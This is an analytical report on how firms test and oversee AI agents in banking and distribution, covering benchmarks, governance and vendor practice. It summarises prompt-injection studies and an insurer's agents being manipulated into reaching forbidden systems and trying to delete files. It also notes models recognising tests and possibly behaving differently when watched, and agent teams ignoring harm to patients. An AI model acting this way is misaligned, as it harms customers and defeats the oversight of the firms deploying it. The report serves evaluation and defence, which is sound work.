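Sierra writes that pass^4 has more than doubled since launch, which is true if the starting point is 9.3%. But Shi and colleagues had already reached 13.4% with the same model and a different search method. Compared with that result, GPT-5.5 is no more consistent relative to its average than GPT-5.2 was. Reliability on these tasks has risen roughly in proportion to average success. That is better than the overall trend Rabanser and colleagues found, but the agent can still do only a fifth of the tasks dependably.

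Gemini 3.8 Flash looks better on the Salesforce tasks. It completed an average of 85.5% of them per round over three rounds, and 78.2% of them in all three. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks in each round, it would have completed only about 63% in all three. Its failures are therefore concentrated on particular tasks, which a firm can hand to people.

Even so, results on individual tasks can change while the total stays the same. Gemini completed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks had different results. A bank that compared only the totals before and after a supplier's update could miss that its agent had started to fail on joint accounts and improved on address changes.

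### Faults in the tests

An agent can pass some τ-bench tasks by doing nothing. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that never calls a tool passes unless the test also requires particular information in the reply. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a do-nothing agent would pass 38% of the original airline tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o did.

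Testers can easily find this fault by running an agent that does nothing and checking its score. Shi and colleagues ran a similar check on the banking tasks by removing the agents' access to the documents, and average success fell to about 2%. It didn't fall to zero because two tasks test whether an agent avoids inventing an answer when the information is missing. Testers can repair a faulty task by requiring the agent to explain the refusal, or by pairing the task with a similar one in which the customer does deserve the refund.

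Other faults make agents look worse than they are. Rabanser and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found errors, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous request, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. When they used only the other 26, every agent's accuracy rose. The agents' confidence also proved more justified than it had seemed, because some correct and confident work had been marked wrong on the faulty tasks.

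Sierra has been repairing the benchmark. Its announcement of τ³-bench, the current version, mentions corrections from outside users. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a training-methods paper that uses the benchmark, counts more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that some tasks are still impossible or have more than one right answer, and that the benchmark's way of combining scores overrates some models. A supplier that quotes a τ-bench score should therefore say which version it used.

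An agent can also be given the test tasks in advance. In December 2025, Princeton University withdrew one agent set-up's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the set-up's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Public benchmarks are especially prone to this problem, since anyone can download them and use them for training. A bank can mostly avoid it by writing its own tasks and keeping them private.

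A benchmark can be free of errors and still leave most of a company's policy untested. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes counting the rules that the agent has an opportunity to break in at least one task. To test the rule that passengers may correct their details but not change the number of travellers, for example, a task needs a customer who asks the agent to remove a traveller. Counting every rule that is relevant to a task would overstate coverage, because almost every task involves most of the rules in some way. A bank can apply the same measure to its own tests, and might find that two hundred conversations about overdraft fees never test its rules for joint accounts.

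Reading the logs of failed runs provides information that scores don't. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives reviewers a procedure for separating violations that followed a customer's persuasion from those the agent committed on its own. The two kinds need different fixes. An agent that gives way under pressure needs limits in the surrounding software, while one that cancels the wrong booking without pressure may need a clearer way to look up bookings.

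### Simulated customers and models that recognise a test

Almost all these results depend on a language model playing the customer. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service expertise read 194 conversations from the banking test. The readers found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to prevent success. Huang and colleagues found one faulty simulation in a sample of 20.

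The simulator's error rate of about 2% can't explain why agents fail half the banking tasks. Shi and colleagues say the rate is comparable on the telephone tasks, but it matters more there, because once agents score 99%, the simulator's mistakes may cause much of the remaining failure.

These reviews show that the simulated customer followed its brief, but not that real customers behave the same way. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers lack much of the variety of real ones, who may know little about banking, use local expressions or write ungrammatically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and measured how much the simulated customers' behaviour differed from theirs. Since many agents are sensitive to wording, a bank should include real customers' messages in its tests, with personal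 details removed.

The agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report released with the model in November 2026, records more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). The finding isn't specific to customer-service tests, but those tests contain plenty of clues, such as invented firms and customers who reveal facts on cue.

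An agent that misreads a fee schedule would probably do no better if it recognised that it was being tested, because it lacks the ability to read the schedule correctly. Recognising a test could matter a great deal, however, for rules that an agent is able to follow but sometimes doesn't, such as checking identity before every refund. The agent might always check in the test but skip the check when a real customer is impatient. A bank can look for this by comparing how often the agent skips the check in testing and in logs of real conversations. If the rates differ for similar requests, the bank cannot safely rely on the test results to judge whether the agent will follow that rule.

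### How often attacks succeed

The customers in the studies above are at worst pushy or mistaken. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, deliberately leave out attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public exercise of 2025, a competition in which participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. They tried to make the agents break their rules, for instance by disclosing data or carrying out forbidden financial transactions. The participants made 1.8 million attempts at prompt injection, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

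That is only about 3% of attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but in the researchers' follow-up tests of 19 models, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more resistant.

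The US AI Safety Institute found a similar effect when it tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The testers also developed new attacks against this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

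Newer models have replaced all of those tested in these two exercises and may resist attacks better, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to an agent that a bank deploys today. But repeated attempts will probably still raise an attacker's chance of success. A supplier that reports a 1% success rate for attacks should therefore say whether the rate is per message or per attacker, and how many attempts each attacker had. The deployer can also limit attempts, for example by passing a customer to a member of staff after several refused requests.

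### Teams of agents

A bank may divide the work of a refund among several agents, with one talking to the customer, another checking identity and a third making the payment. Each agent could pass its own tests while the team performs badly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models, but none of the tasks involved customer service.

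In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because treating enough patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

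Software written by a team of agents caught a smaller share of cases than software written by a single agent. Each team had a manager that divided the work among eight programmers. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models do not always have larger gaps. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't predict how safely a team of agents will act by testing its model as a single agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

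Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work and were less likely to test the finished software. When they saw that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to another agent.

In the sepsis task, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher on safety than teams. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. This is good evidence that those behaviours caused most of the gap, but it isn't proof. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

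Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with the authority to change any other agent's work. This brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level and mostly closed the gap in the news task, although the team using Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

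The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did, and an independent "ethics lead" removed the difference. The gap was smaller with most other models.

A bank could reasonably apply the same remedy to a team of refund agents by making one agent, or preferably a program, responsible for checking the whole case before any money moves. Nobody has shown that this works as well for refunds as it did for sepsis software. The bank would have to test the complete team from the customer's first message to the final payment, even when different suppliers provide the agents.

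### What a score tells a deployer

A poor score on a relevant test is easier to use as evidence than a high one. If the best models fail half the tasks at a fictional bank, a real bank with similarly complicated products should not give an agent wide authority over accounts unless the agent does well in the bank's own tests. An agent that scores 99% on the telephone tasks has shown that it can follow a known procedure and guide a cooperative customer through it, but not that it can find the right procedure among 700 documents.

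The mix of requests a company receives also differs from the mix in the test. All sixteen systems in the Salesforce test did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones, by between 5 and 27 points. An agent could therefore fail far less often than in the test at a distributor whose customers mostly ask where their delivery is, and far more often at a bank that sends it only disputes and complaints.

A deployer cannot estimate its losses from benchmark scores alone, because most tests count every failure equally. It also has to sort the failures by cost and work out which ones its own software would have blocked.

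Public scores are therefore most useful for shortlisting models, preferably using results from the relevant area of business. The deployer then has to test its own system, and the price of running the agent is no longer much of an obstacle. Based on figures from Banerjee and colleagues, a run of all 555 tasks cost about $16 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $191 with Claude Opus 5. At those rates, model fees for 5,000 test conversations would be about $145 or $1,720, excluding the simulated customer and the grading. The larger expense is the time of people who know the bank's policy well enough to write realistic requests and work out the correct result of each.

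## What do banks and other financial firms do before and after release?

The case studies in the FSB's June 2026 draft are the most detailed public accounts of how banks use agents. None describes an agent that can move a customer's money without a person's approval. These banks mostly use AI to help staff, or to propose actions that staff approve or reject.

Only part of the FSB's draft is evidence of what firms do. It puts its recommendations in the present tense, so "Financial institutions carry out testing" is advice, although it reads like a finding. The FSB says that the case studies come from actual practice. It doesn't say this about the further examples in the annexes, so those may be invented. DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026) reports that the final version appeared in October with revisions on agents and a new case about a life insurer.

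### How far banks let agents act

The FSB draft describes a large international bank that uses an agent to look for new kinds of fraud. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day, including card payments and activity in its digital channels. When the agent finds a suspicious pattern, it assesses its severity and drafts a rule to detect it. The bank's fraud analysts review every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It helped cut the bank's fraud losses by more than a fifth in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier.

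The fall in losses is weak evidence of how well the agent works, because fraudsters change their methods and the bank may have changed other controls too. A bank can also reduce fraud by blocking too many payments, and the case study gives no figure for genuine payments blocked by mistake. It also doesn't report how many of the agent's proposals the analysts rejected, which would help to show how carefully they read them.

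This agent never talks to customers, though its rules affect them. Other systems in the draft are further removed from customers. A global bank piloted a platform that gathers news, research and internal information for the staff who manage its corporate clients, and helps these staff write proposals. Preparation time fell by about half, and the bank expected to extend the platform to about 3,500 managers in the 2026 financial year.

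A regional bank has an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from small firms' financial documents with over 80% accuracy and drafts part of the credit assessment. If that means 80% of individual figures are correct, and errors are independent, all ten figures in a ten-figure file would be correct only about 11% of the time. This level of accuracy may be acceptable while a credit officer checks the draft, but not for an agent that goes on to approve the loan.

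Several banks use machine-learning models to approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans, according to the FSB. Such a model makes one kind of decision from a fixed set of inputs, whereas an agent also chooses its own steps. The FSB reports that banks remain more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing parts of the business, because its results are hard to explain and the risks are higher.

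It is harder to tell what agents do in customer service. Financial firms already use agents in customer service, fraud detection and back offices, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The FSB draft adds that chatbots and virtual assistants can handle routine queries, payments and loan requests. But an assistant that "handles" a payment may only follow a fixed script in which the customer chooses the amount and recipient, then confirms. Such an assistant is much less risky than an agent that reads a complaint, decides the customer deserves a refund and issues it.

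### Why adoption figures disagree

If a survey asked banks whether they use AI agents, the bank with the fraud agent would say yes. A bank whose chatbot only answers questions might also say yes, as might one that is trying out an agent on a few internal tasks. All three would say no if the survey asked whether an agent can change a customer's account without staff approval. Both results would be accurate, and a news report about agents in banking could cite either.

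Pilots widen the gap, because a bank that has tried a system with fifty employees can truthfully say that it uses the system. Some surveys also count firms that only plan to use one. The figure of 3,500 managers at the global bank was still a forecast when the FSB reported it.

The adoption rate also depends on whether it is the share of banks or of customer requests. If 60 out of 100 equally sized banks each have an agent that handles 1% of their customers' requests, 60% of banks have adopted agents, but agents handle only 0.6% of all requests.

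A survey sponsor that sells agents has a reason to choose the broad definition, because a high figure suggests to hesitant buyers that their competitors have already adopted agents. The banks that respond also have reasons to slant their answers, since they may want to look modern to investors and careful to supervisors. The most useful figure for judging the risk to customers would be the share of account changes that agents make without a person's approval, but none of the FSB's draft case studies includes it.

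### From proposal to pilot

The FSB divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement, though it notes that firms differ. The refund agent from the earlier examples illustrates the stages before release.

The bank first classifies the agent. The FSB separates a system's materiality, meaning its importance to the bank's survival, critical operations and legal duties, from its risk, meaning the harm it could do. A refund agent that pays out £12 at a time has low materiality but may still be high-risk, because it can read customers' accounts and request payments. A bank that classified agents only by the size of the business they support would test this one too lightly.

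The bank then records the agent in an inventory. Some large international banks have dedicated software for this, which also tracks approvals and unresolved problems, while some banks that use less AI rely on spreadsheets. Some banks also record the tools each agent can access and the limits on it. More advanced banks "certify" an agent, meaning they review it and approve it for use within set boundaries. This is an internal approval, not a certificate from an outside assessor.

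Certification saves work when a bank uses the same agent in several places, but a certified agent can still fail in a new use. For example, a bank may have certified an agent that staff use to look up customers by name, and staff notice when it returns the wrong person. If the bank later connects it to an agent that issues refunds, nobody may notice the mistake until the wrong customer has been paid. The bank therefore has to test the two agents together, even if it has already certified each one.

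After validation, a bank may start with supervised trials and pilots. Staff are good first users because they know the products and can spot wrong answers. They are less useful for testing how the agent responds when an impatient customer leaves out relevant facts or a thief tries to persuade it to make a payment.

A staff pilot can also fail to show how well the AI works on its own. When a manager corrects an AI-written proposal before the client sees it, the result reflects the work of both the manager and the AI. If the bank then lets customers use the system directly, it removes the manager's review, a safeguard that was in place throughout the test.

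A limited customer pilot addresses this if it is large enough. If the refund agent handles 1,000 requests from real customers without a wrong refund, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3% by the rule of three. At 10,000 requests a month, that could still mean up to 30 wrong refunds. This bound also holds only if the pilot's customers resemble the rest, which is doubtful if they volunteered.

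Firms often start with less critical uses and expand as they "gain comfort with use", according to the FSB. This gradual approach is sensible, but comfort is a poor test, since staff can become comfortable with an agent simply because nobody has noticed its mistakes. A bank that wants to use a pilot to decide whether to release an agent should set beforehand how many wrong refunds it would accept and how staff will look for them.

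### What credit-model validation misses

Banks already have teams that validate models. A typical example is a credit model, which takes facts about a borrower and returns a number, such as a 2% chance of default. The validators check whether the method makes sense, whether the data resemble the bank's current borrowers and whether the model discriminates unlawfully. They also test it with extreme inputs and compare it with the existing model.

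The central check compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gives 10,000 borrowers each a 2% chance of default, about 200 should default. If 300 do, the model underestimates the risk. The FSB notes that checks like this, which compare numbers with preset thresholds, are relatively easy to automate, whereas judging agents is "a live area of research".

Much of this work also applies to agents. A refund agent, for example, needs independent reviewers, test data that resemble real requests and a comparison with how staff do the job now. But validators who treated it like a credit model would miss several things.

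To test an agent that talks to customers, a bank's validators need simulated or real customers who can respond to what it does. Replaying recorded conversations isn't enough, because the customer's replies depend on what the old agent said. If the old agent asked for a date of birth and the new one asks for an account number, the recorded reply no longer answers the question. By contrast, validators can test a new credit model on last year's applications, because the applicants' incomes don't depend on which model is used. Even then, some data is missing, since the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

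The bank may also never learn the right answer. Loan defaults show up in its records whether or not anyone looks for them, but a customer who receives £24 instead of £12 may never mention it, and one who is wrongly refused a refund may give up. A low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent works. Someone who knows the policy has to work out the correct result for a sample of cases.

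Validators also need to examine more than the model. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, focuses on the deployed system, including what it can access and what authority it has. It also covers whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. In the double refund, the bank had permitted each payment but had not intended the outcome.

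A credit model usually gives the same borrower the same score until someone changes the model, but an agent may respond differently to the same request an hour later. The FSB lists stability as a performance measure, and in one of its annex examples staff test a document-summarising system by repeating a query several times over hours or days. For a refund agent, a bank would have to compare the tool calls and payments across runs as well as the wording.

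### What firms' tests have found

The clearest case in the FSB draft of a test stopping a release is the postponed trading model mentioned earlier, which was not an agent. It did not consistently beat the bank's existing non-AI model, and its training data did not represent the data it would work with after release. Its complexity also made it harder to assess, so the bank kept the old model.

This bank compared the new system with the one it already had, a demanding test that many AI projects skip. A new model can look impressive on its own and still be no improvement on the old one. A bank could test a refund agent the same way, by having simulated customers contact both the agent and the bank's call-centre staff and comparing the mistakes each makes. Staff also issue wrong refunds, so an agent that is wrong 1% of the time might be an improvement.

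The case study does not state how much better the new model had to be, or whether the bank set that margin in advance. None of the case studies in the June draft reports a threshold that a firm set before testing. The FSB recommends such thresholds where possible, but its case studies do not show how often firms use them.

A large life insurer's tests are more relevant to agents. According to DIGIT, the insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

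This is good evidence that at least one large insurer tests what its agents do as well as what they write. To its credit, the insurer also seems to have looked for problems by trying to manipulate its agents. A firm that never does this will record fewer problems, but it will also know less about how its agents behave.

But DIGIT covers the case in a single sentence, which leaves out how many attempts the testers made and what, if anything, stopped the agents. If the insurer's software blocked every forbidden request, the models were easy to manipulate but the limits around them worked, and the insurer could reasonably continue while checking that the limits covered every tool. If the agents could have deleted the files, and only the test environment protected the real ones, the insurer would have to remove their permission to delete files before release. An instruction not to delete files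 would be a poor substitute, because the testers had already talked the agents out of their instructions.

It would also matter whether the testers posed as customers or employees. An agent that gives in to any member of the public is a much bigger problem than one that gives in to an employee with a company login, since an outsider can try again as often as the firm allows.

The FSB's annexes give an example of a firm that starts more cautiously. It gives its first agents simple operational tasks and tests every task they are allowed to do, repeating the tests at different times. Staff also try to force the agents to do forbidden things, such as accessing financial accounts. Despite these tests, the firm keeps the agents away from financial accounts, from work with legal or regulatory requirements and from customers.

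If a firm follows this example, its test results apply only while those restrictions remain. Passing a hundred tests on internal filing does not show that an agent can handle an angry customer with two accounts. Giving the agent access to customers is a material change, so the firm would need to retest it, even if the model is the same.

### Approval by staff

Many banks could reasonably release an agent that still makes mistakes if a person approves its riskier actions. Under the final guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune. For payments, the FSB draft suggests that one or two people approve those above a certain value, or that only staff be able to send instructions to the payment system.

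A limit on value is easy to program and leaves staff with a manageable amount of work. Suppose 5% of 10,000 monthly refund requests are for more than £50. At three minutes each, checking only those would take staff about 25 hours a month, compared with 500 hours for all the requests. However, a value limit would not have sent the two £12 refunds to a person. The bank would need other triggers, such as a second refund on the same account within a month, or a payment to an account the customer has never used.

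Approval works only if the staff who give it check the requests. The FSB warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without thinking, and suggests investigating staff who approve everything. For example, if 3% of the refund agent's requests were wrong in tests, staff should refuse about 15 of every 500. If they refuse none, either the agent is much better than it was in tests or nobody is reading the requests. The bank can find out which by adding a few requests it knows are wrong.

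A person approving a refund also needs to see the original message and the account record, not just the agent's summary. If the agent has picked the wrong customer, its summary will describe a reasonable refund for that customer, and the reviewer can catch the mistake only by comparing the message with the record.

Each approval matters even more at the fraud bank, because a single rule may affect thousands of payments. Before approving a rule, the analyst should read it and also see which past payments it would have blocked and how many of those were genuine.

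### Monitoring, updates and withdrawal

In the FSB's annex examples, firms monitor AI agents by reviewing a sample of their work. This takes little work, but a small sample will usually miss rare faults. If a bank reads 200 randomly chosen conversations a month, it has about an 18% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000. If it handles 10,000 conversations a month, that fault would affect about ten customers.

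Software can run some checks on every case, such as comparing refunds with the fees on the accounts to flag any fee that the bank has refunded twice. People can then spend their time on conversations that need judgement, such as those in which the agent refused a refund. The FSB also recommends watching which tools and records an agent uses, since an agent that starts to query databases it doesn't need may be exceeding its task or under attack.

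Suppliers can change a system without the bank doing anything, and the FSB warns that they may replace the underlying model without adequate notice. Some large international banks have responded by requiring suppliers to notify them of changes, checking release notes for new AI features they have not approved, and scheduling regular reassessments. These banks apply the same controls to AI they buy as to AI they build. When a supplier discloses too little, they take extra steps, which may include running their own tests or requiring a contractual promise to cover losses.

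The last of these, a supplier's promise to pay, protects the bank more than its customers, because it may cover the cost of a wrong refund but doesn't make one less likely. Reading release notes reveals a change only if the supplier mentions it. A bank can guard against unannounced changes by running the same set of test conversations every night and investigating when the results shift.

A bank needs to be able to stop an agent when something goes wrong. The FSB describes options from a "kill switch" that shuts a system down completely to a gradual return of its work to people. Going back to an earlier version may be difficult or impossible, for example if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. The bank therefore needs enough trained staff to take over the work, which becomes harder to guarantee as the agent handles more of it.

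An agent can leave work unfinished when it is switched off. DFSA treats completing this work and reconciling the results as part of recovery. Suppose the bank shuts down the refund agent after it has requested a £12 payment but before it has received confirmation. A member of staff who sees the open request may issue the refund again, so the shutdown can lead to a double payment. Staff need a list of the agent's unfinished tool calls and need to check each one against the payment system before they do anything else.

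### Are caution and existing controls enough?

Some in the industry acknowledge that agents pose new problems for risk management. EFR, a group of chairs and chief executives of European banks and insurers, writes that both sectors are "gradually integrating agentic capabilities" and that agents amplify known risks. It says it is essential to identify and assess the new risks in good time. The FSB, which consulted financial firms and their suppliers, says governance of agents is still evolving rapidly.

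One bank's history suggests that governance can lag behind use. The FSB draft describes a global bank that put AI into tools used by tens of thousands of employees. As adoption grew over a couple of years, the bank found that leaving development to separate departments had limitations. It then created a central AI group, reporting to the chief executive, to coordinate deployment and apply risk and security standards consistently. The case study presents the change as a success, and it was probably an improvement, but the bank made it after the tools had spread.

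The industry says banks have workable controls for AI. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other financial firms, told the FSB that its members have long used AI. It generally supported the proposed practices and considered them well suited to mitigating new or significant risks from agents.

There is a good case for this view. Banks had payment limits, dual approval and daily reconciliation long before they had AI agents, and none of these controls depends on how well a model reasons. A payment system that rejects a second refund of the same fee will do so whether an employee or an agent requests it. Banks also have independent risk staff and auditors, which many other businesses lack. As long as agents only draft proposals for staff, a mistake has to get past a person before it reaches a customer.

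However, banks designed many of these controls for people. An employee who misreads the refund policy might make twenty mistakes before a colleague notices, while an agent could make the same mistake in every relevant conversation overnight. A review of payments the next morning would find the problem only after the bank had paid the refunds. The bank can limit the total an agent may refund in an hour, but it has to recognise that such a limit is needed.

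Firms' caution also protects customers only as long as it continues. The Express Tribune reports that financial firms' growing interest in agents was one reason for the stronger final guidance. A bank that keeps its agents away from customers' accounts today avoids one risk, but it has not shown that its tests would be good enough if it later gave the agents access.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The FSB's case studies don't name the firms, so a customer can't find out whether her bank is the one that reviews every fraud rule or one that keeps its inventory on a spreadsheet. The FSB chose the cases to illustrate good practice, and most report benefits such as time saved, so they are a poor guide to the average bank. Even the better cases leave out the number of tests, the failure rate and the result that would have prevented release.

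The regional bank's credit assistant shows why such details matter. According to the FSB, it matched human reviewers at spotting inconsistent data and signs of fraud "across all test cases", but the case study doesn't give the number of cases. A perfect result on 1,000 cases would be impressive. On ten, it would mean little, because an assistant that missed one case in five would still have about an 11% chance of getting them all right.

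Banks have good reason to keep some results private, because a published account of a successful attack would help thieves. But a bank could publish totals without telling anyone how to trick its agent. These could include how many refunds the agent issued last year, how many of them staff later reversed, and how many customers successfully challenged a refusal.

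## What do distributors, consultancies and software suppliers do?

Some wholesale distributors give AI more freedom with orders than the banks in the FSB's case studies, which keep a member of staff between the AI and the customer's money. In the first quarter of 2026, an AI system at Ingram Micro, one of the world's largest distributors of computers and software, turned about 230,000 customer emails into orders worth more than $1 billion, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Ingram Micro Expands AI Across Platform, Automates Sales, and Order Processing* (2026). That was 78% more emails than a year earlier. The MSP Summit's *Ingram Micro Wins Patents for Turning AI Into MSP Insights* describes the process as running "without human intervention", although staff may still check some orders, such as unusually large ones.

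### Orders, quotes and sales

Suppose a customer emails to ask for the same switches as last month, but forty this time, sent to the Leeds office. The system has to find last month's order, pick out the switches, change the quantity, set the delivery address and place the new order. It might order forty boxes of ten instead of forty switches, or treat a forwarded copy of the email as a second order. Ingram Micro's emailed orders are worth over $4,300 on average, so a duplicate costs far more to put right than a £12 refund.

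Such a system may not strictly be an agent. The model might only read the email, with ordinary software then creating the order in a fixed sequence, which would leave the model little to decide. But the system still acts, so testers have to compare the order it creates with what the customer asked for.

A distributor can test a system that handles order emails more easily than a bank can test a refund conversation, because an order email is usually complete when it arrives. Ingram Micro could rerun last year's emails through the system and compare the results with the orders that customers accepted. Customers would also report many mistakes themselves, since someone who is sent forty boxes by mistake is more likely to complain than someone who is refunded an extra £12.

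Distribution Strategy Group reports the number and value of the orders, but not the number of mistakes. An error rate of 1% would mean 2,300 wrong orders a quarter, though staff who enter orders by hand make mistakes too.

Ingram Micro's system also answers emailed requests for prices. By November 2026 it could return quotes instantly, according to *Ingram Micro's Bill Brandel* (Fairfield, 2026). A wrong quote can be expensive too, because a customer offered a server at a tenth of its price will probably accept quickly.

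A third system, a sales assistant called IDA, contacts customers and recommends purchases. Distribution Strategy Group reports that IDA made more than 153,000 contacts in the quarter, which led to over $800 million in sales, and that the sales opportunities it supported became orders at four times the usual rate. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) had reported three times the usual rate in March, when sales connected with IDA made up a mid-single-digit percentage of the company's total.

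These figures are weak evidence that IDA causes the extra sales. If it contacts customers who are about to buy anyway, its success rate will be high even if its messages have no effect. Ingram Micro could test whether they do by having IDA leave a random group of suitable customers alone and comparing what they buy with what the rest buy.

### Customers who connect their own agents

Most of Ingram Micro's customers are resellers, which buy equipment and software for the businesses they serve. The company now lets them connect their own AI to its ordering platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to other software. In August 2026, Ingram Micro announced that hundreds of resellers were using the hub that includes this connection. Its chief executive, Paul Bay, expects agents to do most of the business with each other (Fairfield, 2026, *Ingram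 Micro CEO After Two Record Quarters*).

Reports differ on what the connected agents can do. *英邁國際年會推模型上下文協議 AI代理助攻通路業績飆近四倍* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on an analysis by the research firm Futurum Group, lists searching for products, getting quotes, placing orders, renewing subscriptions and returning goods. One reseller in Ingram Micro's announcement also calls the connection "read, write". But the Austrian uses listed in medianet's *KI-Systeme in wenigen Minuten anbinden* (2026) are all look-ups, such as prices, stock and order status. Features vary by country, according to Ingram Micro's *What is MCP?*, so the number of connected resellers doesn't show how many have an agent that can spend money.

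Ingram Micro does not choose the agents its resellers use and cannot test every one. It can test its own software by sending requests directly, without an AI model, to check whether the software refuses a duplicate order, an order above the reseller's credit limit or a request for another reseller's prices. The reseller has to test whether its agent orders the right goods.

Ingram Micro has a sandbox, a practice environment in which mistakes don't affect live systems, for at least some of its connections. Its *API Overview* offers the sandbox to resellers who write their own ordering software. In the setup instructions for MCP, however, the reseller is instructed to select a live (production) account and paste the connection's address into an AI tool. A reseller who does this without testing elsewhere will find the agent's mistakes in real data, and possibly in real orders.

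Channel Insider's *Ingram Micro MCP Server Connects AI Agents to Xvantage* (2026) reports that Sanjib Sahoo, Ingram Micro's platform head, urges resellers to start experimenting and says some connected their systems in about an hour. That is not enough time to learn how often an agent orders the wrong thing.

At its November conference, the company advised resellers to manage each agent like a new employee. 葉 reports that this means giving the agent its own credentials, a responsible owner, the fewest permissions it needs, monitoring and an expiry date for its account. This is good advice on access because it would limit the damage from a stolen credential and make it easier to trace who ordered what. But it wouldn't stop an agent with the right credentials from ordering forty switches instead of four. Preventing that error requires tests or a limit on order size.

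The August announcement calls the connection secure but doesn't describe how Ingram Micro tested it. It also doesn't mention tests of the company's own AI. Firms rarely put test results in a press release, so the omission isn't evidence that the company skips testing, but it leaves resellers with no test details to check.

TD Synnex, another large technology distributor, is taking a similar route. In October 2026 it added ready-made agents and an MCP connection to its reseller portal (Kovar, 2026, *TD Synnex’s PartnerFirst AI Push*). TD SYNNEX's *In the News* quotes its chief executive, Patrick Zammit, as saying that the company was "about to finish securing" its AI and would then let employees create agents. Securing the system first is the right order, though Zammit was describing a plan.

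TD Synnex also sells agents to resellers. On its sales page, *Agentic AI*, the company promises traceable operations, "governance built in" and hand-over to people when needed, but gives no test results to support these promises. A reseller could check traceability by asking for the complete log of one order, including every tool call and its result.

Both companies sell AI products, so they are probably ahead of distributors of valves or surgical gloves, and their practice is a poor guide to the rest of the trade. A medical distributor would also need tighter limits on its agent. If the agent replaces an out-of-stock item with a similar one, an unsuitable substitute could reach a patient before anyone notices the change on the invoice.

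### Three jobs for one consultancy

A consultancy can use AI in its own work for clients, build agents for clients, or test agents that someone else built and report on them. Knovel Engineering did this kind of testing for City Developments, as described earlier. A large firm may do all three, sometimes for the same client.

Suppose a consultancy builds a bank's refund agent and the bank then hires it to test the agent. The consultancy knows the system better than anyone, but a bad result would expose its mistakes and might delay its final payment. Its testers may also overlook the same problems as its builders. Assigning a separate team to the tests reduces that risk, but the consultancy still has a financial interest in a good result.

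The conflict of interest can be less direct. A consultancy that earns fees from installing one supplier's agents has a reason to judge that supplier's products leniently, even when another firm installed them. A consultancy that relies on a model for its own work may be reluctant to publish that model's weaknesses.

Audit firms face stricter rules. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission bars a listed company's auditor from designing or implementing systems that generate information significant to the company's accounts, unless the auditor can reasonably conclude that it won't have to audit the results. The international code of ethics for accountants has a broader rule for audit clients such as banks, insurers and listed companies, prohibiting any non-assurance service that might lead the firm to review its own work during the audit. An agent that issues refunds for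 a bank creates entries in the bank's accounts, so these rules would often stop the bank's auditor from building it.

But auditors' independence rules exist mainly to protect the audit of the accounts. An audit firm can build an agent for a bank that it doesn't audit. If the firm later issues a formal assurance report on that agent, the code again requires independence, but a "readiness review" sold as consulting may fall outside that requirement. Consultancies that don't audit accounts, such as McKinsey and BCG, are not subject to the auditors' rules. A bank that wants an independent test has to require independence in the contract. It should ask whether the tester built any part of the system, earns money from the system's suppliers or hopes to be hired to fix it.

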